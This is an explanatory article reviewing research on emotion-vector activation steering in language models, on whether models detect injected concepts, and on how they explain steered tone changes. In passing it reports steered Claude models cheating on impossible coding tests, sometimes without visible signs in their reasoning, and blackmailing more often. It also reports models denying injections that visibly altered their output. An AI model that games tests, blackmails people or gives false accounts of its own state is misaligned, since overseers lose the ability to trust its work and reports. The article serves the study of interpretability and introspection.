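# How language models explain mood shifts caused by activation steering

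## Emotion vectors, activation steering and the question of cause

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity while it runs. The prompt and the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) stay the same. When the vector represents an emotion, the tone of the output tends to shift, so the same request gets a warmer or colder reply.

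When activation steering changes a model's tone, the cause doesn't appear in the conversation. If a user asks why the tone changed, the model may still give a plausible explanation, attributing the change to the user's last message, the task or its own character. Psychologists call a fluent, false explanation given without intent to deceive a confabulation. Whether the model's answer is a confabulation depends on what the researcher added to its activations and what the output would have been without that addition.

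### The residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the larger OLMo-2-32B has 64. At each token, the model keeps a vector of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

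Layers also use information from earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. The model stores this information in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text at every step. Adding a vector to the residual stream at one token can therefore influence much later tokens, even after the researcher has stopped adding it.

### Extracting an emotion vector

The most detailed work on emotion vectors comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words include "afraid", "irritated" and "worthless".

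They first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion word, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. The prompt forbade the word and its direct synonyms, so a story had to show nervousness in other ways, such as by having the character wipe his palms on his jeans. Without that rule, the resulting vector might have represented little more than the presence of the word "nervous".

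Next they ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the mean across all the emotions to remove what every story shares, such as English prose and narrative form. The remainder for "irritated" is whatever sets irritated stories apart from emotional stories in general.

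One more cleaning step followed. The team collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to explain half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who rebuilt the method for two small open-weight models, write the removal as

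v = u − Σₖ (u · pₖ) pₖ

Here u is the vector before cleaning and each pₖ is a neutral direction of length one. u · pₖ is the amount of u that lies along pₖ, which the formula subtracts. In Claude, this step mostly reduced noise, and the qualitative findings held without it.

In one test of the vectors, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose varies. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, activity along "afraid" increases and activity along "calm" decreases. The main axis of variation among the 171 vectors also tracks human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81. van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, so this geometry is not unique to Claude. However, they did not test steering. Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry as a sanity check.

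The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, token by token, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, a story character and the assistant. The team looked for a persistent emotional state belonging to the assistant and found no convincing sign of one, which complicates the use of the word "mood". Steering makes the emotion representation steadier than usual, because the researcher keeps adding the same vector.

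### Adding the vector back

Steering itself takes one line:

h ← h + c·v

The residual stream at the chosen layer and token is h, the emotion vector is v, and c is a number that the researcher sets. A negative c pushes the stream away from the emotion. The later layers then process the altered stream as usual.

The value of c alone says little, since vectors differ in length and so do residual streams. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, a study of injected pain states, therefore gives the relative strength

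ρ = ‖c·v‖ / h̄

where the double bars mean length and h̄ is the usual length of the residual stream at that layer. Suppose h̄ is 40 and an irritation vector has length 8. With c = 0.5 the addition has length 4, and ρ = 4/40 = 0.1. Reaching ρ = 0.5 takes c = 2.5. If the vector happens to lie at right angles to the stream, the weaker injection turns the stream by about 6 degrees and the stronger one by about 27.

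Comparisons between studies are approximate because the studies calculate h̄ differently. Ferrara averages the length at the final token of eight task prompts, while Sofroniew and colleagues average over a large dataset. Two injections with equal ρ can also differ in how many layers and tokens they are applied to.

Claude was asked to describe what it is like to explain complex science in simple terms, with the "hostile" vector applied to the words naming the activity. At strength 0.1, its answer was ordinary. At 0.3 it accused the explainer of "exposing your own ignorance and insecurity", and at 0.5 it wrote plain abuse with no mention of the science. The "blissful" vector had a visible effect at 0.1, where Claude called the activity "wonderful". In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 45 strengths in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the pleasantness of the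 text changed steadily with steering strength, by about three quarters of a point in either direction on a five-point scale. A wrong explanation is most plausible at the low end of such a range, where the tone has changed but the prose is still coherent.

### Evidence that the vectors cause behaviour

A vector could be active during angry text without helping to produce it. To rule this out, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model's preferences. They listed 64 activities, from proofreading to helping a fugitive, and had the model choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They computed an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity from these choices. Then they split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words for the activities in one half, at strength 0.5.

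Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, while "hostile" lowered them by 303. If the scores follow the chess convention, an activity that used to win half its contests would win about 77% of them under "blissful" steering and about 15% under "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted preference beforehand (r = 0.85).

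That settles the causal point, though 0.5 is a high steering strength. At that strength, the model's description of an activity sometimes left out the activity altogether, so part of the 212 points may come from a garbled option. At 0.3, steering with "blissful" led the model to call defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity", presenting the injected pleasantness as a property of the task.

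Steering can also change what a model does while its wording stays neutral. The same team gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, and counted how often the model cheated. When the team steered with the "desperate" vector, the cheating rate rose from about 5% at strength −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. Both figures come from steered runs, so the 5% is not a baseline. On one task, which required summing a list impossibly fast, the unsteered model cheated 30% of the time and the model steered at +0.05 cheated every time. A transcript the team published from the +0.05 condition contains no clearly visible sign of desperation or any other emotion. In it, the model reasons methodically towards a shortcut that checks ten numbers out of a possible 100,000.

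Steering against "calm" by the same amount also produced cheating every time, but the text was visibly agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Anthropic's plain-language companion piece, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reports cheating without such signs in "some cases", and neither publication gives a count. In a separate blackmail test, steering with the "desperate" vector at 0.05 raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% on an early snapshot of the model, but the model's reasoning was openly frantic.

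Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used a stricter design that holds the text constant. They had models write about two "zones" with meaningless names, without steering. They then fed the finished text through the model again and added a pleasant or unpleasant vector only at the passages about one zone. With steering off, they asked the model where it would like to continue. Only the key-value cache differed between conditions, yet in five of seven open-weight models the choice still shifted with the sign and size of the added vector.

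The injected state seems to attach to the object here too. Steering passages that described a visit by a woman named Maya moved the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits did (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models). Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value of the zone. Because this result is a choice rather than an explanation, it does not show that a model would blame the zone if asked, though it makes that kind of answer easier to imagine.

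In the last experiment, OLMo-2-32B had a tool for clearing an unexplained "adjustment". The model used it on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% under random vectors. In one transcript, it used the tool and wrote in the same turn that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The model could see its own gloomy text in this experiment, so the text may have prompted it to use the tool.

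Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and are mediated by these internal representations. They add that functional emotions do not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether models have any. A "mood shift" in a steered model is likewise a change in tone and behaviour with a known internal source, and it does not show that the model feels anything.

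### Three questions for a steered model

In a hypothetical trial, a user sends a model two budget spreadsheets in turn and asks for a review of each. The first review, without steering, is friendly and compliments the clear labels. Before the second, a researcher switches on an irritation vector at ρ = 0.1 and leaves it on. The model finds a real error, a freight cost that appears twice, and writes, "Row 14 duplicates freight. Fix it." In a sham trial, identical except that nothing is injected, the second review is as friendly as the first.

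The researcher can now ask the model whether anything in its state has changed. Reporting a change counts as detection. Asking what the state is tests identification, and "irritation" would be correct. Asking why the second review was so curt asks for causal attribution, and the correct answer is the injection.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. Ferrara scores the first two separately because a model that reports sadness under injected pain has detected a change but misidentified it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards various emotions and compared the tone of its free text with its answers to a multiple-choice question about its current emotion. With one set of vectors in every layer, about 73% of the free text carried the intended emotion, but the model picked that emotion from the list only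 1.7% of the time. With vectors from another dataset in just two middle layers, the figures were about 75% and 98.6%. The 98.6% doesn't prove insight, since a vector that makes angry words more likely may simply make the model more likely to choose "anger".

Identification and attribution also tend to happen together. Sun and colleagues describe a view from psychology in which a person starts with a vague pleasant or unpleasant state, and an emotion forms when the person attributes that state to a cause and names it. For example, a pleasant jolt becomes surprise when the person attributes it to an unexpected gift. They use the idea as a modelling choice and make no claim about what models feel. But a steered model that writes "I was frustrated by the duplicate rows" also names a state and a cause together, and only the state is close to the truth.

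In one Anthropic sample, Claude was steered with "happy" at 0.5 and asked how it felt. It wrote that it was "energized by the chance to chat and help out", attributing its mood to the conversation although nobody had asked for a cause. This is a single continuation, and cheerful text would contain such phrases anyway, so it doesn't show how often models explain steered moods this way.

In the spreadsheet trial, the model's answer to "why so curt?" could take any of six forms.

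| Kind of answer | What the model might write | How it compares with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "My tone was the same in both reviews." | Wrong about the tone; names no cause |
| The conversation | "Your second message was brief, so I was too." | Misattribution |
| The task | "This file had a serious error and needed directness." | Misattribution |
| A stable trait | "I'm direct by nature." | Misattribution |
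| An unknown internal cause | "Something in my processing shifted, but I don't know what." | Right in kind, though possibly a guess |
| "I cannot tell" | "I see the difference but can't say what produced it." | No misattribution |

The task answer is the hardest to dismiss because it is partly true. The file did have a serious error, which is why the review mentions row 14. But the error alone does not explain the curt tone the user asked about, since the same file got a friendly review in the sham trial. The trait answer also fails, because a disposition present in both reviews cannot by itself explain why only one was curt.

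The fifth answer may only look like success. A model that has learned about steering from its training data could answer "something in my processing" whenever a user complains about its tone. If it gives this answer just as often in sham trials, the answer carries no information about the vector.

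## Injection strength and when a model notices

Suppose the researcher in the spreadsheet trial turns the irritation vector up slowly instead of switching it on at ρ = 0.1. The reviews become curt at some strength, and the model begins to report a change in its state at another, perhaps different, strength. The detection threshold is the strength below which a model reports a change no more often than it does in sham trials. If the reviews become curt below this threshold, there is a range of strengths at which the model has to explain a change of tone that it has not noticed.

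Most detection experiments inject concepts such as bread or oceans and tell the model beforehand that someone may tamper with its activations. A user who complains about a curt review gives no such warning, so models probably notice steering less often in that situation than in these experiments.

### Lindsey's concept-injection test

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduced the test that most later work copies. Its main results concern Claude Opus 4.1.

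The procedure starts with a vector for a single word. Lindsey gave the model a request such as "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer, and subtracted the average of the same recording for other words. The result is a vector that represents bread. Lindsey built 50 of these vectors from randomly chosen words.

The prompt then introduces a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and does so on half of the trials. It asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The vector is injected from the line break before the trial question through the end of the model's answer.

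Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and stayed coherent. The order matters because a steered model can also infer an injection from its own words, as anyone reading the transcript could. In one trial with a late-layer injection, Opus 4.1 first denied any injected thought, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes.

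At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model both detected the injection and correctly named the injected concept, so the rate of detection alone may be higher. When nothing was injected, Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. Some "helpful-only" variants, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusing requests, claimed injections far more often when there were none, so a yes from those models is weaker evidence of an injection.

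### Too weak, too strong, and in between

The success rate in Lindsey's experiments peaks at injection strengths 2 and 4. Each strength is a multiplier on the concept's own vector, so converting it to the relative strength ρ requires the lengths of both the vector and the residual stream.

At low strengths, the model typically reports detecting nothing. Some of these injections may be too weak to notice, but certain concepts went undetected even at strengths sufficient for others. At high strengths, the concept dominates the response. With "dust" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote about a faint speck of dust as though it could see one, and with "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At even higher strengths, the text is often garbled.

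The most informative failure for mood shifts occurs between these extremes. With "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The model denied detecting an injection, then wrote a sentence that the injection had plainly changed. Lindsey does not report how often this happened.

Detection depends on the layer as much as on the strength. Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers, and injections at later layers tended to make it produce the concept without recognizing it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. Averaged over strengths, detection in Qwen3-235B ranged from 53.9% at layer 30 to 3.6% at layer 80. In Llama-3.1-405B it ranged from 31.7% at layer 30 to 4.3%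 at layer 70. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 sham trials and Llama only 50.

These percentages are shares of the coherent answers only. Coherence fell as strength rose, and Lederman and Mahowald kept any strength at which at least 5% of answers stayed coherent at every layer and detection peaked at 25% or more. A high detection rate can therefore apply to only a small fraction of all answers. The same method also needed strengths of 3.5 to 6 in Qwen but 7 to 10 in Llama, so a threshold measured on one model is of little use for predicting another's.

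Detection rates vary just as widely between concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B, at one fixed layer and strength, detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" 0% of the time. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey also had the impression, without measuring it, that Opus 4.1 noticed concepts with some emotional colouring more easily, which would favour noticing moods. Random vectors, which have no meaning, were much harder to notice. Opus 4.1 noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it noticed only 9 in 100.

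Of these influences, wording may matter most in a real conversation. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the answer was yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 injection trials showed any apparent recognition of the concept. The version of the test with the explanation therefore overstates what a model would report unprompted to a user who has never heard of steering.

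However, the explanation does not seem to work by giving the model a reason to talk about the concept. Lindsey tested a version that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues found moderate detection and no false alarms in two open-weight models, both with a similar prompt and with a prompt that falsely gave the injection rate as 20% and told the model to be conservative.

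### Signals that never reach the answer

A model that denies noticing an injection may still have information about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for this information inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the steering before they questioned the model.

Researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the opening exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched the steering off and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The wording was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not infer the answer from it. With the steering off, information about the injection could reach the model's answer only through the key-value cache.

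The team measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", rather than sampling answers. With no extra information in the prompt, the injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. Anyone sampling answers would have concluded that the model noticed nothing.

The team examined the intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The injection covered layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. A difference between injected and sham trials appeared around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in injected trials. Most of the difference disappeared in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their two larger models. In trials where those models coherently answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no"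 in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in sham trials.

The prompt can increase how much of this signal reaches the model's answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explains how information about earlier states travels through the key-value cache and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the false-positive figure rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%. The document is also persuasive, since it tells the model that claims about its inability to introspect are wrong, but persuasion alone should have raised the false-positive figure more.

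The rest of the experiment, which combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background documents, doesn't show that a model needs accurate information about introspection. Accuracy, averaged over injected and sham trials, was highest (84%) when a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" was paired with meaningless filler text. The accurate description paired with the explanatory document reached 70%. The vague question is also easier, since a model could answer it from the concept itself without detecting that anyone had added it. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

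When the prompt falsely stated that researchers had retrained the model's weights to favour a concept, accuracy was similar to when the prompt described the intervention correctly. The model's "yes" answers tracked whether there was an intervention, but did not distinguish altered activations from altered weights. So a model that notices a change could still misattribute it if the question suggests the wrong cause.

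### A default "no" and what overrides it

Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism a model uses to detect an injection. They worked mainly on Gemma-3-27B, injecting at layer 37 of 62, and broke the model's computations into features, small components that respond to particular patterns.

Researchers found a group of features in layers 45 to 61, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no" when asked whether it detects an injection. The gates are most active when nothing has been injected, so the model answers "no" by default. Just after the injection point, hundreds of thousands of other features, called "evidence carriers", suppress the gates. Each becomes more active as the injection gets stronger along that feature's preferred direction. Some are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond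 to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal writing. When enough evidence carriers are active, the gates become less active and the model can answer "yes".

The team tested this account by intervening at each stage. Resetting the top-ranked gates to their unsteered values during an injection cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the steered gate values into a run without an injection produced claims of an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small set of carriers was essential, which suggests that many weak signals combine.

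This mechanism offers a reason why detection has a threshold. A weak injection activates some carriers but leaves the gates on, so the model outputs "no". In the unmodified model, detection was 10.8% at strength 2 and about 39% at strength 4. The mechanism also helps explain why the model detects some concepts more often than others, since the main gate stayed more active for concepts the model tended to miss.

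Models learn their default "no" in the training that comes after they have learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma-3-27B claimed an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues then followed OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published the model at each stage of training. It learned to tell injected trials from sham trials during direct preference optimization (DPO), not during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In DPO, the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. False alarms fell to about zero at that stage, and the model still detected injections at a moderate rate.

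The team reproduced the effect by training the fine-tuned model themselves. Ordinary DPO produced a detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate. When the preferences were shuffled at random, the gap was 0.6 points, and when the model was trained only on the better answers, false alarms were more common than true detections. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject. Berg and Kaiser report a parallel in OLMo-2-32B, an earlier model of the same family, where hidden pleasantness has little influence on choice after supervised fine-tuning and its influence grows mainly during DPO. It is not known whether the two abilities share any mechanisms.

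Post-training also seems to suppress detection. Chat models learn to refuse certain requests, and a single direction in the residual stream controls much of that behaviour. When Macar and colleagues removed it, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates survived the removal, so reluctance to claim inner states appears to suppress detection separately. Training a single fixed vector and adding it to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from that training, with no false alarms. The threshold therefore depends partly on how readily the model reports a disturbance, as well as on the disturbance's size. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart of the fading signal in their own model but have not tested the link.

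### Does steering just push models towards "yes"?

All of this evidence relies heavily on models answering yes. If an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question, a yes to "do you detect an injected thought?" is not evidence that the model noticed the injection.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detecting the Disturbance* that this happens in Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted the model's logit for "NO" from its logit for "YES" (logits are the scores a model converts into probabilities). Without an injection, the difference on the detection question was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19. The team counted any movement towards "YES" as a detection, so the model appeared to be 97.3% accurate.

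The same injection moved the gap by +3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. The "accuracy" looks even odder because −3.96 plus 3.19 is −0.77, so on average the model would still have answered "NO".

Lindsey had checked for a general bias toward "yes" by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose natural answer was "no", and found no increase in yes answers. The post *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open-weight models, argues that counting answers can miss such a bias. For example, an injection might add 4 to the logit gap (the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit) on every question. If the gap for "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −10, the chance of "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change to notice by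 counting answers. If the gap for the detection question starts at −3, the chance rises from about 5% to 73%.

Measured in logits, the average advantage of the detection question over factual questions was close to zero across those 14 models. Some models showed a large advantage, and others an equally large disadvantage. The post's explanation is that steering makes a model less certain, which weakens strong preferences for either answer. Answers to obvious "yes" questions should then shift towards "no", and in several models they did. Other models behaved erratically, but across all the questions, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits before steering predicted most of the shift.

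The post also reports a test in which models were asked about one concept while another was injected. When asked whether they detected a thought about oceans, the models moved towards "yes" by about the same amount whether the injected vector was for oceans or for masquerades. This is evidence against the models reading the content of the injection, but they may still notice that something is wrong without knowing what, which is how Lederman and Mahowald interpret their own results.

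When a small model answers while steering is still on, a bare "yes" is very weak evidence that it noticed the injection. The evidence from larger models is stronger but imperfect. Lederman and Mahowald asked their steered Qwen model several absurd questions in the same format as the real one. At layer 30 and strength 6, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below the rate for the real question at that layer. At many other layers, though, the model was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, which looks like a bias tied to this style of prompt.

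Greater uncertainty also cannot by itself push "yes" to the 97% that Gemma-3-27B reached for "trees", because it can at most make "yes" as likely as "no". Macar and colleagues add that for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the explanation, because reversing a vector that pushed towards "yes" would push towards "no". It is weaker evidence against the uncertainty account, since a push in either direction could make the model more uncertain.

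A member of the Latent Introspection team replied in the comments that the post's experiments kept steering active during the answer, which adds noise and makes the injected concept easier to name. The team avoided both problems by switching steering off before the question. The bias towards "yes" is smaller in this design but still present. Responses to control questions with obvious answers barely changed, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on the detection question. But responses to "confusing" questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts they shifted more than responses to the detection question did.

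### Tests that a "yes" bias cannot pass

A cleaner approach is to avoid yes-or-no questions. Hahami and colleagues injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence had the stronger injected thought. They then swapped the strengths so that a habit of answering "1" wouldn't raise the score. With injection at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7 and 73% for strengths 2 and 6, compared with 50% for guessing. In a harder version, the model had to pick which of ten sentences carried an injection, and it was right 88% of the time with injection at layer 2.

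So the model that failed the yes-or-no test does carry usable information about the size and location of a disturbance, but only when the injection comes very early. Accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8 in the ten-sentence test and beyond layer 10 in the comparison. Mood steering usually targets deeper layers. Berg and Kaiser, like Ferrara, steered this model at layer 16, where Hahami and colleagues' results give no reason to expect it to notice. An injection in the first few layers may also resemble a change in the words, which would make the task closer to reading than to introspection.

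In 2026, other researchers tested whether models could learn from examples to judge the strength of injections into their own activations. They built conversations in which each user turn carried an injection at low, medium or high strength and each earlier answer labeled that strength correctly. The model then had to label an injection of a concept that was not in the examples. Of the five open-weight models tested, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B learned to do this almost perfectly, and they also gave sensible labels to strengths that were not in the examples. Qwen3-8B and two OLMo models improved less and did not extend the scale to new strengths.

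The same researchers then gave models tasks that depended on sensing an emotion. In one, the model had to add two numbers and double the result only if it sensed a particular emotion, such as anger, in the user's turn. Injections of other concepts served as distractors. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B again did best, though Gemma handled anger, joy, sadness and love much better than fear and disgust. In a harder task, the model had to summarise one amendment to the US Constitution, or the next one if it sensed the emotion. Only Gemma stayed clearly above the baseline, and it nearly solved the task when anger was the target and it was given examples.

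These results are the best evidence in this group that an injected emotion can be available to a model as information. The answer is a number, so neither a drift towards "yes" nor a tendency to talk about anger can explain a correctly doubled sum. But the prompt named the emotion to look for, and worked examples usually showed what to do with it. A user who asks "why so curt?" gives the model neither the emotion's name nor examples.

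### Three strengths that need separate measurements

Any emotion vector has three injection strengths to measure: the weakest that changes the tone of the text, the weakest that the model reports, and the strongest that leaves the text coherent. Many studies measure only one.

Tone changes gradually as steering gets stronger. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated the emotional intensity of steered text. Between strengths of 0 and 0.35 on that study's own scale, average ratings rose for five of six emotions, all except surprise. Fear went from 0.85 to 4.80 and anger from 0.91 to 3.10. Joy was strongest at 0.30 and weakened with more steering. Raters were not asked about the models' self-knowledge, so the ratings cannot show when a model would notice the steering.

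Berg and Kaiser raised the steering strength in steps in seven models and checked coherence and tone at each step. A setting passed if at least three quarters of the passages avoided very short answers, loops and a shrunken vocabulary, and if the text shifted measurably in the intended direction when the model read it back with steering off. The strongest setting that passed for both pleasant and unpleasant steering was 0.15 of the usual stream length in Gemma-3-27B and 0.30 in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. It was 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.70 in Mistral-Small-24B. These are upper limits for usable steering. Berg and Kaiser did not look for the weakest strength that changes the tone or test detection at each strength.

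To test coherence, the researchers who taught models from examples found the largest injection that still let the model answer simple arithmetic questions correctly, for each model, layer and concept. Gemma-4-31B did best on the emotion-and-addition task at 0.4 of that limit, and Qwen3-32B at 0.8. So at least these two models, once trained, can attend to an injection that is too weak to make them incoherent.

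Ferrara's study of injected pain, sadness and fear comes closest to measuring all three on the same models. At ρ = 0.3, the lowest strength tested, most answers to neutral tasks already differed from the unsteered ones. The models almost never reported a change, even at ρ = 1.5, the highest strength. When Ferrara left the steering on during the question, most reports at ρ = 1.5 were unusable, but at ρ = 0.6 the models still responded to the question.

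| Study | Models | Change in the text | Noticing | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | Visible in examples, no rate | About 20% at strength 2, counting only correctly named concepts | Breaks down at high strengths |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-405B | No separate test | Up to 53.9% and 31.7% of coherent answers, depending on layer | Falls as strength rises |
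| Berg and Kaiser | Seven open-weight models | Measurable shift in pleasantness | No test by strength | Upper limits from ρ = 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Ferrara | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Most answers differ from ρ = 0.3 | Almost none up to ρ = 1.5 | Reports break down at ρ = 1.5 if steering stays on |

In Ferrara's models, therefore, there is a wide range of strengths at which steering changes the output but the model doesn't report it. But an answer that differs from the unsteered one may not differ in tone, and the evidence for an unnoticed change of tone is thin at ρ = 0.3 and much stronger at ρ = 0.6. On ten prompts ending in "I feel:", Llama-3.1-8B used self-critical words in three completions at ρ = 0.3 and in nine at ρ = 0.6.

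The answer is less certain for Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues found that a "blissful" vector affected Sonnet 4.5's text at 0.1 of the stream's length, but they did not ask the model whether it noticed. Lindsey did ask, but tested Opus 4.1 and used strengths that do not convert to the same scale. The "ocean" reply shows that Opus 4.1 can deny an injection that has visibly changed its words, but not how wide the range of strengths is where this happens, or whether a mild irritation would fall inside it.

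## What models report under injected pain, sadness and fear

In the spreadsheet trial, the model does ordinary work under steering and is asked about its state only later. The closest existing experiment used pain, sadness and fear instead of irritation. Ferrara steered three open-weight models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The models nearly always failed to name the injected emotion, and their most common answer was that nothing had changed.

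### A pain vector that mostly produces shame

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) devised the pain vector in *The Pain Axis*. They wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories described pain in a broad sense: physical injury, loss, humiliation, acting against one's values, and repeated failure. The other five described things that share something with pain but don't involve it, such as fear, anger or the feel of a weighted blanket. To get the vector, they subtracted the mean activation for the second five categories from the mean for the first five, and cleaned the result in much the same way as the emotion vectors from Claude. The vector therefore leaves out much of what pain has in common with other unpleasant states.

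Text generated under the pain vector has little to do with the body. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the vector to 25 models during neutral prompts, stronger steering moved the text from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure. Ferrara likewise found no word for physical pain in any of 160 completions from Llama-3.1-8B. A steered model that reported "sadness" would therefore be roughly right, so it is fairer here to test whether a model notices the injection than whether it names the injected concept.

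### The trial

Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to remove the stock reply that an AI has no feelings. The 32B model denied having feelings in all eight test replies before that training and in none afterwards. Testing the models with the adapter helps show whether the habit of giving this stock reply is the only reason a model doesn't report its state.

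Each of these five configurations worked through 120 neutral tasks. The vector was active at every token of the task and the answer, at ρ = 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 or 1.5. Tagliabue and colleagues used about 0.6.

The question came in a new turn, in one of three wordings:

- A "research check" told the model that researchers might have altered its activations, and asked it to attend to its internal state and not to the content of its answer.
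- A self-described interpretability researcher claimed to be able to inject a pattern of activity and asked whether the model had noticed one.
- A first-person question asked, "how do you feel right now?", and mentioned no intervention. A user might plausibly type this one.

With every wording, the model had to choose one of five answers (pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing) and state separately whether anything had changed.

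### What each control rules out

The pain study used three controls from a framework that Ferrara (2026) built a few months earlier in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, and added two more. Under this framework, a report counts as evidence of introspection only if simpler explanations fail.

| Control | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Same task and question, nothing injected | Whether the model gives this answer regardless |
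| Matched random vectors | A meaningless vector disrupts the output as much as the pain vector does | Whether the model notices disruption rather than pain |
| Text-only | The model sees its own steered answer, with no vector anywhere | Whether the model infers the state from its words |
| Someone else's passage | Steering stays on while the model judges the tone of a neutral passage | Whether steering pushes every judgement of emotion towards the same label |
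| Unsteered reader | An unsteered model judges the steered answer as another person's text | How visible the emotion is in the text |

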